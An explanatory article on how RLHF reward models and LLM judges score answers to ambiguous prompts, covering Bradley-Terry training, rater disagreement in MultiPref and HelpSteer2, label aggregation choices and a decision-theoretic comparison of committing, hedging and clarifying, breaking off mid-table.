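# How reward models score answers to ambiguous prompts: committing to one reading or hedging

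## Reward models and the ways to answer an ambiguous prompt

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score. Developers train it on records of which answers people preferred, then use its scores to train a chatbot. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Because training pushes the chatbot towards high-scoring answers, a quirk in the scores can become a pattern in its answers.

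Ambiguous prompts are difficult for this procedure. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) defines a question as ambiguous if it has several distinct interpretations that lead to different answers. Incomplete prompts, at least, are common. In *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (2024), Herlihy, Neville and colleagues ran a classifier over 600 prompts from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations. It placed more than 23% of them in the most severe class, where a good answer depends on something the user left out. A chatbot can respond to an ambiguous prompt by picking one interpretation, or reading, and answering that. It can also show the user that there are others. Some researchers suspect that chatbots guess at the user's meaning so often because preference training favours picking one reading.

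### From preference labels to a trained policy

The standard recipe, which starts with people comparing answers, goes back to InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of four answers gives 6 pairs and a ranking of nine gives 36, and each pair yields a preference label, which records which answer ranked higher for that prompt. Other projects show raters just two answers at a time, as *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) did. Raters often also say how strongly they prefer the winner, but according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), most developers drop this information and keep only which answer the rater chose and which they rejected.

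The resulting record has no field for how the rater interpreted the prompt. OpenAI told its labelers to do their best to infer what the user wanted and to skip a task that was very unclear. It also conceded that labelers could understand a prompt differently from the person who wrote it. Labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Some of the disagreement surely came from taste or inattention, and the figure doesn't show how much came from different readings.

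Next comes the reward model itself. Developers take a language model, remove the final layer that predicts the next word, and put in its place a layer that outputs one number. To connect the numbers with the labels they nearly always use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the score margin m, the score of A minus the score of B:

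P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2.3 and B a score of 1.3. The margin is 1, and 1/(1 + e^(−1)) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that raters will prefer A 73% of the time. A margin of 0 gives 50%, and a margin of 3 gives 95%. For a 60% preference for A, the margin is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A reward model that had accurately learned a 60/40 split among raters would therefore give the two answers similar scores.

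Training adjusts the reward model to make the labels in the dataset as probable as possible. For each pair, the developers compute a loss, −log P(chosen preferred to rejected), and reduce its average over the dataset. When the two scores differ by 1, the loss is 0.31 if the label agrees with the scores and 1.31 if it contradicts them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, notes that this is logistic regression on score differences. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to a given prompt changes no predicted probability, so the zero point is arbitrary for each prompt. Scores can therefore be compared only between answers to the same prompt, not between an answer to an ambiguous prompt and an answer to a clear one.

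In the last step, the developers train the policy, which is the language model that will become the chatbot. The policy writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model the policy started as. No human looks at these answers, so the raters' views on ambiguity affect the policy only through the scores.

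Developers have since extended this recipe, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes pipelines with many rounds of training. DeepSeek R1's developers, for instance, did most of its reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and added reward models for general preferences at the final stage. Other methods skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on preference pairs. So a chatbot's habit of committing to one reading may have come from a reward model, but the habit alone doesn't prove that.

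### LLM judges

An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to grade an answer or compare two. A well-known prompt from the chat benchmark MT-Bench tells the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, not to favour longer answers, and to pick one side or declare a tie. According to *JudgeStealer* (2026), a judge gets its criteria from the prompt, while a reward model gets them from its training data and usually gives no explanation with its score. Somebody who wants to give credit for covering several readings can therefore add that to a judge's instructions, but with a reward model they would have to change the labels and train again.

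Judges are flexible, but their verdicts can shift with the wording of the instructions, the order of the two answers and the randomness of text generation. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), which used both judges and reward models to compare websites, adds that a reward model with enough training data from the right domain can be more accurate and cheaper to run. *RightDiff* (2026) treats generative reward models, a hybrid of the two, as a separate family. They are trained for judging, as reward models are, but they write out an assessment before naming the better answer, as a judge does.

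An experiment on an LLM judge is thus weak evidence about trained reward models, and vice versa. But many developers now use LLM judges to produce the preference labels that reward models learn from. If a judge tends to pick answers that commit to one reading, a reward model trained on its labels will probably do the same.

### The Jungle Book question

*What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Who voiced the snake in The Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 animated film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. The wording gives no sign of this ambiguity, so only someone who knows that there are two films will notice it. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) calls such cases knowledge-dependent ambiguity and separates them from ambiguity that is visible in the text of the question.

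Tang and colleagues conclude that a language model that has learned about only one of the films can't offer a second reading. In their tests, larger models found more of the valid answers to ambiguous questions, but even the strongest missed many of them. Raters presumably have the same limitation. Someone who knows only the 1967 film will mark "Sterling Holloway" as correct without noticing the ambiguity. OpenAI's rule about skipping very unclear tasks wouldn't have removed this prompt from the data, because the prompt doesn't look unclear.

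People who type the same words can want different things, and in different proportions. *Clarify When Necessary* (2023) represents this by giving each request its own probability distribution over what users mean by it. For the Jungle Book question, suppose that 60% of askers mean the 1967 film and 40% the 2016 film. These numbers are invented, but they allow some arithmetic. A chatbot could reply in any of these forms:

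- Committed answer: "Sterling Holloway voiced the snake."
- Committed answer with a stated assumption: "Assuming you mean the 1967 film, Sterling Holloway voiced the snake."
- Multi-reading answer: "Sterling Holloway voiced the snake in the 1967 film, and Scarlett Johansson did in the 2016 film."
- Clarifying question: "Do you mean the 1967 film or the 2016 film?"
- Vague answer: "A well-known performer voiced the snake, and many viewers remember the part fondly."

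The committed answer gives 60% of askers what they wanted and misleads the other 40%, who have no way of noticing. Stating the assumption doesn't raise the 60%, but it warns the other 40% that the answer is not for them. That warning justifies treating a stated assumption as a separate form of answer, as *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) does. The paper studies AI agents that research a question and write a long response, and it sorts their behaviour into asking the user, stating an assumption and going ahead, and showing no sign of having noticed a gap.

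The multi-reading answer serves everybody and adds only one clause. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* trains models to produce such answers as a list of interpretations, each with its own answer. It expects at most five interpretations and suggests that a clarifying question may work better when there are more. In *Position*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) use a related but wider notion, calling a response Overton-pluralistic if it presents all the reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that the public finds acceptable. The reasonable answers include rival opinions on a question that everyone understands the same way, so not every Overton-pluralistic response deals with an ambiguity.

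A clarifying question delays the answer by a turn but can let the model give each user the right one. A vague answer is true under both readings but too general to be useful. According to *AQuA* (2026), which deals with ambiguous questions about images, people may infer the meaning from context, give every answer when there are only a few, or ask, depending on the situation.

### Doubt about the question and doubt about the facts

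*Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (Cole, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes denotational uncertainty, which is about what the user meant, from epistemic uncertainty, which is about what is true. To get the probability of an answer, the paper multiplies the probability of each reading by the probability of the answer given that reading, then adds the results.

If a chatbot has both cast lists right but cannot tell which film the user has in mind, its doubt is entirely about the question. The probability that "Sterling Holloway" is the answer the user wants is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.6. If the user instead asks who voiced the snake in the 1967 animated film, and the chatbot is only 60% sure that it was Holloway, the probability is also 0.6, but the question is clear and all the doubt is about the facts.

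The two cases need different remedies even though the number is the same. Asking "which film?" resolves the first but doesn't help with the second, where the chatbot needs to look up the cast or admit that it isn't sure. Cole and colleagues found a similar gap when they tested PaLM, a Google model from 2022. The probabilities that PaLM assigned to its answers gave some indication of doubt over the facts but could not detect doubt over the meaning. Their best method for spotting ambiguous questions was 58% accurate, only slightly better than the 53% they would have got by calling every question ambiguous.

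A chatbot can add wording such as "I'm not sure, but I think" to any of the forms. "I'm not sure, but I think Sterling Holloway voiced the snake" is still a committed answer. An asker who meant the 2016 film learns from it that Holloway may be wrong, but not that there is a second film. A chatbot can also put "I believe" before each half of the multi-reading answer or before the name that follows a stated assumption. It can begin a clarifying question with "I may not be able to help, but" and a vague answer with "I'm not certain". The multi-reading example above has no such wording and presents both halves as fact.

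Researchers use the word "hedging" for several of these kinds of answer, and their definitions conflict. Herlihy and colleagues define a hedge as a response that gives many answers, conditioned on factors the chatbot is uncertain about. Ellinger and Groh (2025), in *It Depends*, define hedging by conditional or speculative wording. Their test conversations mention, for example, a helicopter, an owl and a drum before the user asks "Why can it fly?" A reply that begins "If you're referring to" counts as hedging even if it explains only one of the two flying things, while a reply that plainly explains both counts as an answer attempt. By this standard, the two-film answer to the Jungle Book question isn't a hedge, but putting "if you mean" before each film would make it one. In everyday use, hedging can also mean staying vague. A statement such as "reward models punish hedging" could therefore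 be true of one kind of hedging and false of another. For example, low scores for "I'm not sure" would not by themselves predict low scores for an answer that names both films.

### The causal argument

In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) speculate about why chatbots assume one reading of an ambiguous prompt. Raters usually judge a single reply without seeing how the conversation would continue. A clarifying question helps only in later turns, so raters may prefer a "complete but presumptuous" answer. This explanation doesn't require raters to disagree with each other. A longer argument starts from disagreement among raters and traces its effects through training. It has five premises, and each could be false even if the earlier ones are true.

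1. Raters split because they read the prompt differently. One has the 1967 film in mind and prefers the answer with Holloway, while another thinks of the 2016 film and prefers the answer with Johansson. Something like this happens when people answer questions themselves: in NQ-Open, a dataset of real Google queries, Zhang and colleagues report several distinct answers for about 42% of the development questions, though some of these differ only in format.
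2. The split becomes one label. Dataset builders commonly merge the judgments of several raters, by majority vote or by averaging and rounding, and the minority's reading disappears from the record.
3. The reward model learns a firm preference from such labels. In the Jungle Book case, it would put the Holloway answer ahead of the Johansson answer by much more than the 0.41 that a 60/40 split warrants.
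4. That preference favours committed answers over answers that acknowledge another reading. This takes more than the third premise, since a model can score Holloway far above Johansson and still score an answer with both names above either. Herlihy and colleagues in fact conjecture that preference training encourages direct answers and long multi-answer hedges alike, at the expense of clarifying questions. Sorensen and colleagues think that RLHF may steer models towards Overton responses to the extent that users prefer them, and call for further study.
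5. The policy reproduces the preference and commits to one reading. Chatbots do behave this way: in *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), the models typically gave an answer in more than 95% of cases and rarely asked a clarifying question. But they could have picked up the same habit from the example answers that developers use before any reward model comes in.

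## How a split among raters becomes one label

Public preference datasets usually give one merged label per pair, so users can't tell whether the raters disagreed. For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained the individual judgments behind two such datasets with their creators' help. They then trained reward models on the data and examined the scores, which makes their paper the most direct test of the first three premises.

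### How often raters disagree, and over what

One of the datasets, MultiPref, has about 10,000 pairs of answers, each judged by four raters. They picked the better answer or declared a tie, and marked the winner as significantly or slightly better. In the other dataset, HelpSteer2, three to five raters judged each of about 12,000 pairs. They scored each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5 instead of comparing the two, so Zhang and colleagues inferred preferences from the scores, treating a difference of 1 as a slight preference and a difference of 2 or more as a significant one.

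A pair counted as diverging if raters disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had a significant preference. Two raters leaning slightly towards A and two leaning slightly towards B would not count. Even so, about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2 diverged. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some raters significantly preferred one answer while others significantly preferred the other. Overall agreement was low, at 0.27 on MultiPref and 0.39 on HelpSteer2, measured with a version of Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

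To find out why raters disagreed, the authors read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes. Three authors then coded 50 new pairs from each dataset and could assign several causes to one pair. They agreed moderately well on the exact set of causes, with a kappa of just under 0.6. The table shows the share of diverging pairs each cause applied to.

| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
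|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal over safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal over the model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Each column adds up to about 160% because the causes overlap. For instance, a long answer may also use a different format, and a rater may dislike both.

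The authors call a task underspecified when the two answers address different, valid interpretations of the prompt. One HelpSteer2 prompt asks the chatbot to pretend to be a server running PostgreSQL, a database program. One answer introduces itself as a robust and scalable server, while the other prints a command prompt and asks what to do next. A rater who expects a character and a rater who expects a simulated database will disagree for the same reason the Jungle Book raters did.

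Raters do split over readings, but most of their disagreement has other causes. In MultiPref, 20% of the 39% is about 8% of all pairs, and the same calculation for HelpSteer2 gives about 5%. Verbosity came up as a cause about twice as often. The samples were also small, and even if the authors had based the shares on all 150 pairs they read from a dataset, a 20% share would have a margin of error of about six percentage points.

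These figures may understate the effect of ambiguity, because the category covers only pairs in which the two answers take different readings. One MultiPref prompt is a garbled sum, "Three x 9 minus s3v3n EQ-uals", surrounded by extra punctuation. One answer says the sum can't be evaluated, and the other offers "one possible interpretation". The authors use this pair as their example of disagreement over capabilities, although it also shows raters splitting over whether a chatbot should guess at an unclear prompt. An ambiguous prompt can also produce no disagreement. If all four raters know only the 1967 film, for example, they will agree on Holloway.

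The authors worked out the causes by reading the pairs. A rater who preferred the command prompt may just have liked the shorter answer.

### Three ways to treat a three-to-two split

Suppose five raters compare the answers "Sterling Holloway" and "Scarlett Johansson". Three choose Holloway and two choose Johansson because they have different films in mind. Dataset builders can keep the majority's choice, discard the pair, or keep all five labels.

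MultiPref's official labels follow the majority, according to *ResponseRank* (2025), which uses the dataset to study how reward models can learn preference strength. The five judgments become one record with Holloway as the winner, the same record five votes for Holloway would have produced. It omits how many raters disagreed and why.

With Holloway as the only label, the loss function from the previous section gives a loss of 0.51 at a margin of 0.41 and 0.05 at a margin of 3, and the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. Training on this label therefore pushes the margin past 0.41, though the length of training or other pairs that push the scores in a different direction may limit it.

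Majority voting also makes the result depend on who happens to be on the panel. If 60% of possible raters think of the 1967 film, a random panel of five will still have a Johansson majority about 32% of the time. Over many questions with the same 60/40 split, majority labels would favour the more popular reading 68% of the time. A reward model that learned this average correctly would have a margin of 0.77 instead of 0.41, so majority voting would exaggerate the split even if the model memorised no individual labels.

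In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a later dataset in the HelpSteer series, each pair received three to five judgments, and the label is the rounded average of the three that agreed most closely. If the three Holloway raters gave similar scores, the two Johansson raters would have no influence on the label.

The second option is to discard the pair. HelpSteer3-Preference's developers left a pair out of reward model training if even the three closest judgments were more than 2 points apart, because they took such a gap as a sign that the task was too subjective or that raters had missed something important. In the Jungle Book case, the three Holloway raters could be close enough for the pair to stay in. If there were only three raters in total, and they split two to one with strong preferences on both sides, the pair would be dropped. Zhang and colleagues note that HelpSteer2's public release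 of about 10,000 pairs also leaves out samples with high disagreement, and they restored those samples for their study.

Even researchers who want to learn from disagreement sometimes discard part of it. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) converts MultiPref's votes on each pair of answers into the share favoring one answer, counting a rater's tie as half a vote for each, but drops pairs with a share of exactly 0.5. Our three-to-two split would stay in the data as 0.6, while a two-to-two split would be dropped.

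Discarding the pair removes both the misleading label and the ambiguous prompt. The reward model may still have to score answers to similar prompts when developers train the policy. It would then have to generalise from pairs on which raters mostly agreed, which train it to separate answers by large margins. If this conjecture is right, discarding wouldn't prevent the reward model from having firm preferences on ambiguous prompts.

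The third option is to train on every rater's label. The dataset would contain five records of the pair, three with Holloway as the winner and two with Johansson. The average loss would be lowest at a margin of 0.41, where it would be 0.67, compared with 0.69 at a margin of 0 and 1.25 at 3. The two Johansson labels raise the loss at large margins. Storing a single "soft label" of 0.6 gives the same average loss.

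Keeping every label preserves the 60/40 proportion but not the reason for it. Five raters who were all thinking of the 1967 film would leave the same records if two of them clicked the wrong button. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) describe a more general version of this problem in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*. Once a dataset no longer shows which rater gave which label, infinitely many combinations of individual preferences could have produced the same vote shares, so nobody can recover the real one from the shares alone.

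The second premise is therefore true of common datasets, but developers can choose to keep the individual labels.

### What reward models learned from the labels

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the treatment of labels matters by training reward models on top of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta. For each dataset, they trained one Bradley-Terry model on merged labels and another on every rater's label. On HelpSteer2 they also trained regression models, which learn to predict the raters' 1-to-5 scores directly. They tested each model on 500 pairs kept out of training. They also tested two large public reward models, Skywork (27 billion parameters) and Nemotron (70 billion), but only on MultiPref, because their developers had trained both on HelpSteer2.

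The authors sorted the test pairs by how the raters voted. On agreed pairs, no rater preferred the answer that the majority rejected. On tied pairs, most raters declared a tie. The remaining group was the diverging pairs defined above. A reward model that reflected the raters' views should have large margins on agreed pairs and small ones on tied and diverging pairs.

In the table, each percentage is the predicted chance that a rater will prefer the higher-scoring answer. The other figures are average differences in raw score, and their scale varies by model.

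| Reward model | Test pairs | Agreed pairs | Tied pairs | AUROC for spotting disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron | MultiPref | 7.33 | 3.48 | 0.400 |
| Skywork | MultiPref | 84% | 76% | 0.494 |
| Bradley-Terry, merged labels | MultiPref | 79% | 66% | 0.458 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | MultiPref | 67% | 58% | 0.438 |
| Bradley-Terry, merged labels | HelpSteer2 | 75% | 67% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | HelpSteer2 | 72% | 63% | 0.489 |
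| Regression, merged labels | HelpSteer2 | 1.57 | 0.86 | 0.488 |
| Regression, all labels | HelpSteer2 | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.481 |

Every model had smaller margins on tied pairs than on agreed ones, although Skywork's were only slightly smaller. Zhang and colleagues report that margins on diverging pairs were similar to those on agreed pairs, even for the models they trained on every label. That description fits the regression model trained on merged labels a little less well. Its average difference on diverging pairs was 1.22, about halfway between 1.57 on agreed pairs and 0.86 on tied pairs. The difference was higher, at 1.34, on the pairs with the sharpest conflict, where raters significantly preferred opposite answers.

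The last column shows how well a small margin predicts that raters would disagree, measured by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). If we draw one sharply diverging pair and one high-agreement pair at random, and guess that the pair with the smaller margin is the diverging one, the AUROC is the probability that the guess is right. Perfect separation gives 1 and a coin toss gives 0.5.

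All eight results were between 0.40 and 0.49, so a small margin did not warn of disagreement. For Nemotron, the diverging pair had the larger margin 60% of the time. The other results are close enough to 0.5 that they could be chance. If sharply diverging pairs were as common in the test sets as in the full datasets, there were only about 55 of them for MultiPref and 75 for HelpSteer2. The values may also be low because the high-agreement group included tied pairs, which have small margins, so the test would have misclassified many of them as disagreements.

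This supports the third premise, but the premise needs rewording. On MultiPref, training on all labels lowered the prediction for agreed pairs from 79% to 67%, a drop in the margin from about 1.3 to 0.7. A prediction of 67% isn't an especially firm preference, since the correct prediction is 75% when three of four raters choose the same answer. The all-label model did not give a lower margin to the pairs that raters disagreed about. Models trained on merged labels had the same problem with larger margins, so "firm preference" describes them better.

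The experiment also combines all ten causes of disagreement. Most of the diverging pairs involved verbosity, format or other elements of style, and the authors didn't report margins for underspecified tasks separately. Reward models might behave differently when raters split over the meaning of a prompt. Later papers have used MultiPref's individual judgments mainly to test new training methods, and the margin comparison still seems to rest on this one study.

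### Why training on every label didn't solve the problem

By the calculation above, a Bradley-Terry model trained on three Holloway labels and two Johansson labels should end up with a margin of 0.41. It is therefore puzzling that training on all the labels in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, including the conflicting ones, didn't produce small margins on diverging pairs. The paper doesn't settle why, so the explanations that follow are conjectures.

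The calculation applies to a pair in the training data, but the authors tested new pairs. For a new pair, the reward model has no votes and would have to predict from the text that raters will disagree. That is hard to learn when a dataset has only one or two pairs per prompt. *ResponseRank* counts 10,461 pairs and 5,323 different prompts in MultiPref, or about two pairs per prompt. If the Jungle Book question appears once in the training data, its five labels teach the model something about Holloway and Johansson but very little about which other questions have two readings.

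Statisticians originally used the Bradley-Terry model for contests among a set of players. In preference data, raters compare each answer with only a few others. In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) consider it unclear why the model should apply to such sparse data.

A reward model that can't recognise disputed pairs does best by averaging them with the rest. Suppose raters are unanimous on half the pairs in a dataset and split 60/40 on the other half. If the model can't tell the halves apart, it minimises its average loss by predicting 80% for every pair, a margin of 1.39. This is too small for the unanimous pairs and more than three times too large for the disputed ones. The MultiPref results look like a case of such averaging, since training on all labels lowered the margins on both agreed and tied pairs.

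But Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models that predict a distribution of scores, and these identified disputed pairs with an AUROC of up to 0.65, using the same base model and datasets. The text of the prompts and answers must therefore contain some clues to disagreement, but an ordinary reward model has no separate output for it. Its margin has to represent both how much better one answer is and how divided the raters are, so a margin near zero could mean that everyone finds the answers equally good or that half the raters strongly prefer one and half the other.

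Another possibility is that raters split most sharply over very different answers. A reward model scores each answer separately, so two very different answers may get very different scores for reasons unrelated to the split. This might explain why the regression model's margins rose again on the sharpest conflicts. A test could check whether margins grow with the difference between the answers when the vote is held constant.

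### Could the disagreement be rater error?

Many researchers treat disagreement as noise. If they are right, it makes sense to clean the data by majority vote and train the reward model without the dissenting labels. Zhang and colleagues reject this view because they report that factors such as verbosity, complexity and underspecified prompts influenced over 75% of the disagreements. That evidence is weaker than it sounds because none of their ten causes is rater inattention. Their "errors" category covers mistakes in the chatbot's answers, which some raters may overlook or take less seriously than others. People who look for a sensible reason for a disagreement can also usually find one, since two answers nearly always differ in length or format.

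In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) give reasons to doubt the labels. They cite decades of behavioural research in which people answered questions without having an opinion, or made up a preference on the spot. When they removed highly inconsistent raters from the data, the majority judgment of harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. This shows that unreliable raters can change a majority label, but not that they cause most disagreement, and judgments of harm may be less stable than judgments about who voiced a snake. Ghafouri and colleagues also list differing interpretations of the same question as a problem, so their argument is compatible with the first premise.

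Another way to look for error is to estimate how reliable each rater is. *RE-PO* (2025) does this for the 227 raters in MultiPref's official training data while training a policy directly on the preference pairs. It found a reliable majority and gave less weight to the labels of a sizeable group of other raters. The resulting policies did better on AlpacaEval 2, a chatbot benchmark, which is evidence that some labels deserve less weight than others. But a rater who grew up with the 2016 film and often has the less common reading in mind would also disagree with the majority often. A reliability estimate based on agreement could give that person the same low score as a careless rater.

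*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) goes further and corrects individual labels. Its method also trains a policy directly. During training, it measures how far the policy has shifted towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one. It treats the label as correct if the shift is large, as reversed if there is a large shift the other way, and the pair as a tie if the value is near the middle. The paper reports that the method beat ordinary training in most comparisons and could distinguish reversed labels from ties. None of the three categories fits the Jungle Book question, where each label is correct for the film its rater had in mind. If the policy already leaned strongly towards Holloway, the method would probably class a Johansson label as reversed and turn it into another label for Holloway.

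A study of a different dataset gives the error view its best support. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) examined a small reward model from the OpenAssistant project whose training data included about 160,000 pairs from Anthropic, each with one human choice. The reward model still scored the rejected answer higher in 26% of these pairs. Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo label the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and compared the reward model with an earlier version that hadn't trained on Anthropic's data. Where both versions matched the human label, so did GPT-4 Turbo in 86% of the cases in which it had a preference. Where both versions contradicted the human label, GPT-4 Turbo matched the label only 34% of the time.

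When several models disagree with a human label, the label may well be wrong. The models could also share a bias, and Revel and colleagues suggest that they may have learned similar notions of what is helpful and harmless. GPT-4 Turbo had no preference in 73% of the pairs, and the researchers often couldn't tell the two answers apart themselves. They attribute part of the mismatch to "ambiguous entries", meaning pairs without a clear difference between the answers. A prompt with two readings is a different case, because its answers can be easy to tell apart, as "Sterling Holloway" and "Scarlett Johansson" are. With only one human choice per pair, the data also can't show whether a second rater would have disagreed.

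Error and ambiguity probably both contribute to splits among raters, but the datasets make it hard to say how much. Even the detailed MultiPref records that *ResponseRank* describes, which include the time each rater took, don't show how the rater read the prompt. Researchers could ask raters how they read it, or show them the same pair of answers again some weeks later. A rater who clicked carelessly would often switch to the other answer, while one who knows only the 2016 film should choose Johansson both times.

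## Which answer should score highest, and which one does

A reward model that favours committed answers is wrong only when a different answer would have served users better. We can look for such cases by giving each answer to the Jungle Book question a value for how well it serves the user, averaged over the people who might ask.

### What each answer is worth

Let an answer to the right reading be worth 1 and an answer to the wrong reading −L. L is 0 if a wrong answer is merely useless and larger if it does harm. A multi-reading answer is worth 1 − c to everyone, where c is the cost of the extra text. A clarifying question is worth 1 − t, where t is the cost of the extra turn. If a share p of askers mean the more common reading, which we can call the main reading, a committed answer to it is worth p − (1 − p)L on average. Committing is at least as good as covering both readings when

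p − (1 − p)L ≥ 1 − c

which rearranges to

p ≥ 1 − c/(1 + L)

Replacing c with t gives the threshold for committing instead of asking.

Suppose L = 0, c = 0.1 and t = 0.3. With our 60/40 split, the Holloway answer is worth 0.6, the question 0.7 and the two-film answer 0.9. The Holloway answer would match the question at 70/30 and the two-film answer at 90/10. So the chatbot should cover both films here, but it should commit if only one asker in twenty means the 2016 film. A higher L means the split must be more lopsided to justify committing. With L = 1, the Holloway answer is worth 0.2 at 60/40 and matches the two-film answer only at 95/5.

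This is ordinary decision theory. (1 − p)(1 + L) is the average loss from guessing what the asker meant instead of knowing it, which *Act or Clarify?* (2026) calls expected regret. The paper proposes that people ask a clarifying question when even their best action has a high expected regret. For the Holloway answer the regret is 0.4, more than the loss from adding a clause or a turn. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies the same averaging to an AI assistant. The assistant estimates how good an answer would be under each interpretation, weights each estimate by that interpretation's probability, and adds them up to get the value of answering right away.

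The harm from a wrong guess and the burden of covering a second reading vary from prompt to prompt, so no single threshold for committing works everywhere. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) derives the probabilities at which an agent should switch from one action to another and says that a fixed cut-off isn't optimal in general. A chatbot that committed whenever it was 80% sure would be too hasty in the snake example and too cautious when covering the second reading meant writing a second computer program.

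The same calculation applies to the other forms of answer. Stating the assumption lowers L. If L falls from 1 to 0 and the extra words subtract 0.02, the value of the Holloway answer rises from 0.2 to 0.58. A vague answer is worth roughly 0 to everyone, so it beats the committed answer when L is greater than p/(1 − p), which is 1.5 at 60/40. Vagueness therefore makes sense only if wrong answers do that much harm and the chatbot can neither cover both readings nor ask. Each extra reading makes a multi-reading answer longer. If each one subtracts 0.1, covering four readings subtracts 0.3, the same as asking, and with five readings asking is better.

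### Hidden context and the Borda count

Preference labels don't record any of these values, or which film the rater had in mind. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context, meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but doesn't reach the reward model. In their main example, the hidden context is income. A company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to leave the grant out, which helps the majority slightly and hurts the poorer students a great deal.

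Theorem 3.1 of the paper proves that the scores a Bradley-Terry reward model learns from such data rank the answers in the order of their Borda counts. An answer's Borda count, a term from voting theory, is the average rate at which raters prefer it to the other answers in the pool. (The paper also counts a comparison of the answer with itself, which doesn't affect the order.)

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short version of the proof. Training stops changing an answer's score once the model's predicted win rate for that answer, averaged over its opponents, equals the actual average. A higher score means a higher predicted average, so the answer with the higher actual average must end up with the higher score. The theorem assumes that pairs come from the pool at random, that there is unlimited data, and that training can give each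 answer any score.

The Borda count depends only on how each rater orders the answers. If a rater prefers the Holloway answer to the two-film answer, the count is the same whether c is 0.01 or 0.5. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that this can favour a middling answer over a better one. In one of their examples, 60% of people value answer A at 10 and the rest value it at 0. For answer B, 90% value it at 3 and the rest at 1. Everyone values answer C at 2. A has by far the highest average value, at 6, and 60% of people prefer it to each of the others. But B has the highest Borda count, because it beats C 90% of the time. So a reward model could favour a hedged answer even where committing would serve people better.

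Siththaranjan and colleagues also find that the scores do rank answers by average value if hidden context acts like random noise that affects every answer independently and in the same way. Ambiguity doesn't act that way. When the intended film changes from the 1967 one to the 2016 one, the value of the Holloway answer falls from 1 to 0, the value of the Johansson answer rises from 0 to 1, and the value of the two-film answer stays at 0.9.

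A better algorithm wouldn't fully solve this, because comparisons can lack the necessary information. In the proof of Theorem 3.4, one answer is worth 0 to everyone, while half the raters like the other answer and half dislike it. The second answer has the higher average if it is worth 3 to one half and −1 to the other, but the lower average if it is worth 1 and −3. Raters split 50/50 in both cases, so no method can tell the cases apart. Comparisons don't reveal L in our example either. Three raters in five prefer the Holloway answer to a vague one whether L is 0.5 or 3, but its average worth is 0.4 when L is 0.5 and −0.6 when L is 3.

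Ratings can provide the expected values that comparisons lack. If raters give each answer a number and developers fit the reward model by least squares, the best prediction for each answer is its average rating. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this method recovers the expected value, provided that the ratings measure what the answers are worth. That condition is hard to meet. On HelpSteer2's scale from 1 to 5, a useless answer and a dangerous one may both get a 1, and a rater who has never heard of the 2016 film may not give the two-film answer full credit.

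### The same raters, with all labels and with majority labels

Suppose the pool for the Jungle Book question contains one Holloway answer, one Johansson answer, one two-film answer, one clarifying question and one vague answer. As before, 60% of raters think of the 1967 film. Every rater ranks the answer about the film they have in mind first, then the two-film answer, the clarifying question, the vague answer and the answer about the other film. Real raters may rank the answers differently.

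The two-film answer beats Holloway in 40% of comparisons, Johansson in 60%, and the question and the vague answer in all of them. Its Borda count is (0.4 + 0.6 + 1 + 1)/4, or 0.75. The table gives the Borda counts for all five answers, next to their average value at L = 0.

| Answer | Average value | Borda count, all labels | Borda count, majority labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-film | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
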